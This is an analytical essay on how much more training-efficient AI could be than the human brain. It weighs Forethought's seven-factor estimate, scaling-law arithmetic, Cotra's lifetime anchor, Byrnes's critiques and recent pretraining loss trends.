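Artificial networks can share and copy weights, and can use learning rules that need signals no neuron receives. How much better this could make them at learning is a separate question. It came up in the online discussion of Jacob Cannell's essay on the brain's energy efficiency, where a critic tentatively accepted that the brain is efficient but doubted that much about AI follows from this.

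### Is one constraint enough?

The critic's argument can be set out in three steps:

1. The brain is efficient given its constraints, but some of these don't apply to hardware that engineers design.
2. If even one of them severely limits brains and is easy for engineers to avoid, AI could dramatically outperform brains.
3. The brain's efficiency is therefore little evidence about how far AI could go.

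Cannell replied that the main limit on the smallest devices, the energy a conventional computer needs to handle each bit, applies to chips as well. He also gave a more general account of why technology beats evolution:

1. Engineers don't have to make everything from self-replicating parts and common local materials, as organisms do.
2. This freedom mostly gives them high energy density.
3. High energy density is useful for engines and for fast processors.

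This implies that machines should outperform brains mainly in speed.

The critic's argument is valid, but it depends on how severe the constraint is. Removing one limit helps only until another becomes the bottleneck. If a scientist spends half a project thinking and half waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would only halve the total time. Cannell is right about engines and processors, but his second step leaves out weight copying, which depends on identical digital hardware, not energy density.

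The two also disagree about learning. The critic expected the largest gains to come from faster communication between copies, combining more information, not having to learn everything from scratch, and designing for general ability. Cannell thought evolution had left less room for improvement. In his view, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger and given a longer childhood, and language accounts for most of what makes people special. He added that whales and elephants, which have room for much bigger brains, evolved roughly as many neurons as humans.

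The elephant is a weak example. It has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours. Cannell's other evidence was that the human brain already has more synapses than a lifetime of experience can train. The same idea gives the largest factor in the most detailed published estimate of how far AI could surpass human learning.

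### Seven ways to learn better than a person

Forethought's 2025 estimate concerns training efficiency, the ability gained per unit of computation spent on learning. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Forethought supposes that the first AI able to replace human AI researchers might take 10²⁸ calculations to train, which would make it four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Forethought's range is two to six orders of magnitude.

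It then lists seven ways in which AI could become more efficient than a person:

| Source of improvement | Gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data for each connection | 10–100,000 times | 1–5 |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3–10 times | 0.5–1 |
| Better data | 3–300 times | 0.5–2.5 |
| No physical constraints of the brain | 3–100 times | 0.5–2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 times | 0.5–1 |
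| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30 times | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10 times | 0.5–1 |
| All seven multiplied | 7,290–90 trillion times | 3.9–14 |

Forethought considered 14 orders of magnitude extremely high and suspected that it had counted some gains twice, so it lowered the top of the range to 10. It finally estimated that the limits of training efficiency lie 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above human learning. A thousandfold gain in training efficiency means that a given amount of computation produces the ability that would previously have taken a thousand times as much, not that the AI is a thousand times as clever.

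The "physical constraints" are slow signals, the lack of weight sharing and the need for synapses to learn from local information. Forethought points out that computers have their own constraints, such as the overhead of fetching data from memory, and that evolution had the advantage of developing the brain's hardware and learning algorithm together.

### How much comes from the way brains are built?

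Orders of magnitude add up when gains multiply, so each factor's share of the total can be worked out from its logarithm. The physical constraints account for 0.48 of the 3.86 orders of magnitude at the low end and 2 of the 13.95 at the high end. That is 12 to 14 per cent, or about an eighth. (If Forethought's cut from 14 to 10 came entirely from the other factors, the share at the high end would be a fifth.)

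The share grows if it includes the limits on what genes can specify and what brains can copy. Forethought counts the genome's small size under the learning algorithm, because an AI could write a far more complicated algorithm than a genome can hold. It counts copying under coordination, because copies of an AI could exchange their internal activity without using language. With both included, the gain is between 27 and 30,000 times, and the share is about a third (37 per cent at the low end and 32 per cent at the high end).

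A third is probably too much, since the learning-algorithm factor also covers designs that evolution missed because it searches blindly. Forethought gives the analogy of a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending near where it began. A giraffe's cells could presumably grow a shorter nerve, so the detour seems to reflect a limit on what evolution could reach rather than on what cells can build.

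The largest factor, more data for each connection, is harder to classify. Forethought attributes the brain's shortage of data to short lives, since no animal can learn for thousands of years. But a brain that ran a thousand times as fast could take in far more in one lifetime, at least from books and recordings. If the whole shortage counts as a result of slow hardware, the share rises to between 63 and 68 per cent. The share therefore ranges from an eighth to two-thirds, depending mostly on how one classifies the shortage.

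These shares leave out the simplest benefit of weight copying. A company that needs a thousand workers with the same skills can train one model and copy it, which cuts the training computation per worker a thousandfold. A million copies would cut it a millionfold, more than any factor in the table. Copying doesn't make any one worker more able, though, and all of them start with the same gaps in their knowledge.

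Better hardware would add to these gains. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts current chips at about 10¹³ calculations per joule and the limit for conventional computing at 3 × 10¹⁹. The brain, at 10¹⁵ calculations a second and 20 watts, performs 5 × 10¹³ per joule. The paper's limit assumes that erasing a bit uses the least energy physics allows. If a reliable bit instead takes 1 electronvolt, as Cannell assumes, the limit falls to about 6 × 10¹⁷, still about 12,000 times better than the brain if wiring uses no energy. Such chips would use less energy per calculation but wouldn't change how much an AI learns from each one.

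### Is the brain really short of data?

The top of the range for data comes from a formula for language models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of word pieces it learns from. The second and third terms are the penalties for having too few weights and too little data.

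For a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses and a billion data points, one for each second of 30 years, the second term is 0.007 and the third is 1.24, so nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from too little data. The network that reaches the same loss with the least computation would have about 250 million weights and learn from 8.4 billion data points. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so this network would need about 47,000 times less computation than the brain. That is 4.7 orders of magnitude, close to the 4.5 that Forethought reports from a separate calculation.

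But this result also shows that the formula does not describe brains. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and learned from a similar amount of text, but was far less capable than a person. Seconds of experience and word pieces are also only loosely comparable. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay similarly doubted that anyone could convert neurons and years into weights and word pieces even to within a factor of ten.

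Forethought acknowledges that the brain may scale differently, which is partly why its range for the factor is so wide. Without this factor, the other six multiply to between 729 (2.9 orders of magnitude) and 900 million (9 orders), and the physical constraints account for 17 to 22 per cent of those orders of magnitude.

### How solid are the other numbers?

Tom Davidson, who worked on both estimates, said he interviewed people about how AI might learn more efficiently than the brain, asked them to guess how large each gain could be, and then had others review the results. When a reader asked why better data might give a 300-fold gain rather than 3,000 or 3 million, Davidson agreed that the figures for the ultimate limits were especially speculative, and called the range for a better learning algorithm particularly ungrounded. Another reader noticed that the upper figures multiplied to 14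 orders of magnitude, while the paper gave 12. Davidson corrected the total but left the final maximum at 10 orders of magnitude.

Forethought reasonably worries about counting gains twice. Someone who spends ten times as much of their life on relevant material also gets ten times as much relevant data, so the first two factors overlap. A new learning algorithm might work better because it does not have to be local, and that gain could count as either an escape from physical constraints or a better algorithm.

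If the guesses are sound, multiplying all the low figures together and all the high figures together also gives too wide a range. If the seven factors are independent, and every order of magnitude within each range is equally likely, there is a 90 per cent chance that the total lies between about 6.6 and 11.2 orders of magnitude. But the ranges are guesses, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

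Early childhood may leave less room for improvement. One forum commenter argued that people spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and that evolution has had a long time to tune the first couple of years of this process. Better schooling would then have little effect on the total amount of learning a person needs. If one year's worth of learning could not be shortened, improvements to the rest could cut 30 years of learning by at most a factor of 30.

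Others replied that human learning is probably still short of the best that evolution could produce, especially at around the age of ten. The limit of 30 also applies only to learning the same things in less time, whereas Forethought is estimating how much more an AI could learn from the same computation. And an AI company would have to pay for the machine's early childhood only once, because every later copy could start with that learning already done.

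### Do other technologies suggest a limit?

Ajeya Cotra drew a more cautious lesson from technology in a 2020 forecast of AI progress. In one scenario, the "lifetime anchor", Cotra based the computation needed to train a transformative AI on what a person's brain performs in its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ calculations. Cotra multiplied this by an uncertain factor centred on 1,000, because AI would probably be less efficient than a brain, and gave the scenario a weight of only 5 per cent.

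In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Steven Byrnes quotes Cotra's reasons for doubting this scenario. It would probably require an AI to do a brain's job with 10¹¹ or 10¹² calculations a second, at least a thousand times fewer than the brain uses. Cotra saw no strong reason to expect designs so much more efficient than those natural selection had found, and thought the idea inconsistent with "evidence from other technological domains". That evidence included Paul Christiano's survey, which mostly found machines less efficient than organs.

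Byrnes replies that applying this survey counts the same inefficiency twice. The figure of 10¹⁵ calculations a second already converts the brain's activity into a computer's units. At 5 billion calculations per joule, which was his rough figure for existing chips, a computer doing that many would use 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Adding another factor of 1,000 because machines are generally inefficient would raise this to 200 megawatts, which makes no sense. (With the newer figure from Davidson and colleagues, the computer would need only 100 watts.)

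He goes further and expects the factor to be well below 1 once engineers understand the brain's learning algorithm, because a chip could run it without simulating neurons. But if the brain's abilities depend on many details that nobody can simplify, the saving could be small.

Byrnes has the better argument about double counting. But Cotra is right that other technologies give little reason to expect a large gain in efficiency, since the clearest advantages of engines and aircraft are speed, power and load. Other technologies are also poor evidence that such a gain is impossible, because the survey mostly compares energy use and doesn't measure how much a system learns from a given amount of computation.

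In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes gives a reason why engineers might find learning algorithms that evolution missed. People invented and understood every widely used learning algorithm instead of leaving a blind search to discover it, so they can make several changes at once, even if each would be harmful alone. But he also argues that people can design learning algorithms because these rest on simple, general principles. If so, a good one would fit easily in a genome, and the genome's small size would limit the learning algorithm less than Forethought supposes, though it would still limit how much knowledge a baby could be born with.

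### What recent progress in training shows

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of 13 of the company's models on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen during training. The losses were measured before any later training in skills such as reasoning. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

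Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that models' pretraining loss on code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and by about 17 per cent a year after it.

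These figures do not directly measure training efficiency, because loss can fall with more computation or data as well as with better methods. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests an explanation that requires no sudden leap in methods, in which OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. That fits the account in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), where GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4, from almost three years earlier, and the large gains began with GPT-5.3. The same post mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. It expresses doubt about this, but notes that the set of test material is small.

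Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that reasoning models with downloadable weights improved at a fixed loss about half as fast as the best models overall. Two broad indices of AI ability show no sudden break to match the one in the loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR proposes that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers.

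Byrnes tries to separate better methods from everything else in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A widely quoted estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given ability halves about every eight months. Byrnes thinks this mixes together very different kinds of progress, and that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably multiplied efficiency by only about ten, not counting the original switch to transformers. His test case is a small model called nanochat, which matches GPT-2's performance for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. His rough breakdown of that 600-fold saving is:

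| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better suited to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Byrnes guessed the four factors to fit the total, but on these figures better data contributed most, as in Forethought's estimate. The gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method saves 10 per cent in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. No single number therefore describes a learning algorithm's efficiency, which makes it even harder to compare with the brain's.

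Recent progress shows that earlier AI models were trained far less well than they could have been, and that AI can produce groundbreaking mathematics whether or not it learns as efficiently as a person, since a company can use far more computation and text than any brain receives. But we can't tell from the models' losses how close the brain is to a limit, because people are worse than even small language models at guessing the next word of a web page, yet learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text.

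These results also cannot show how much AI gains by escaping the brain's limits. GPT-2 and its successors all use backpropagation and weight sharing, and anyone with their weights can copy them exactly, so these features cannot explain why the newer models learn better. To measure the gain, researchers would have to train networks with and without the brain's limits to the same level of ability and compare the computation each needed.
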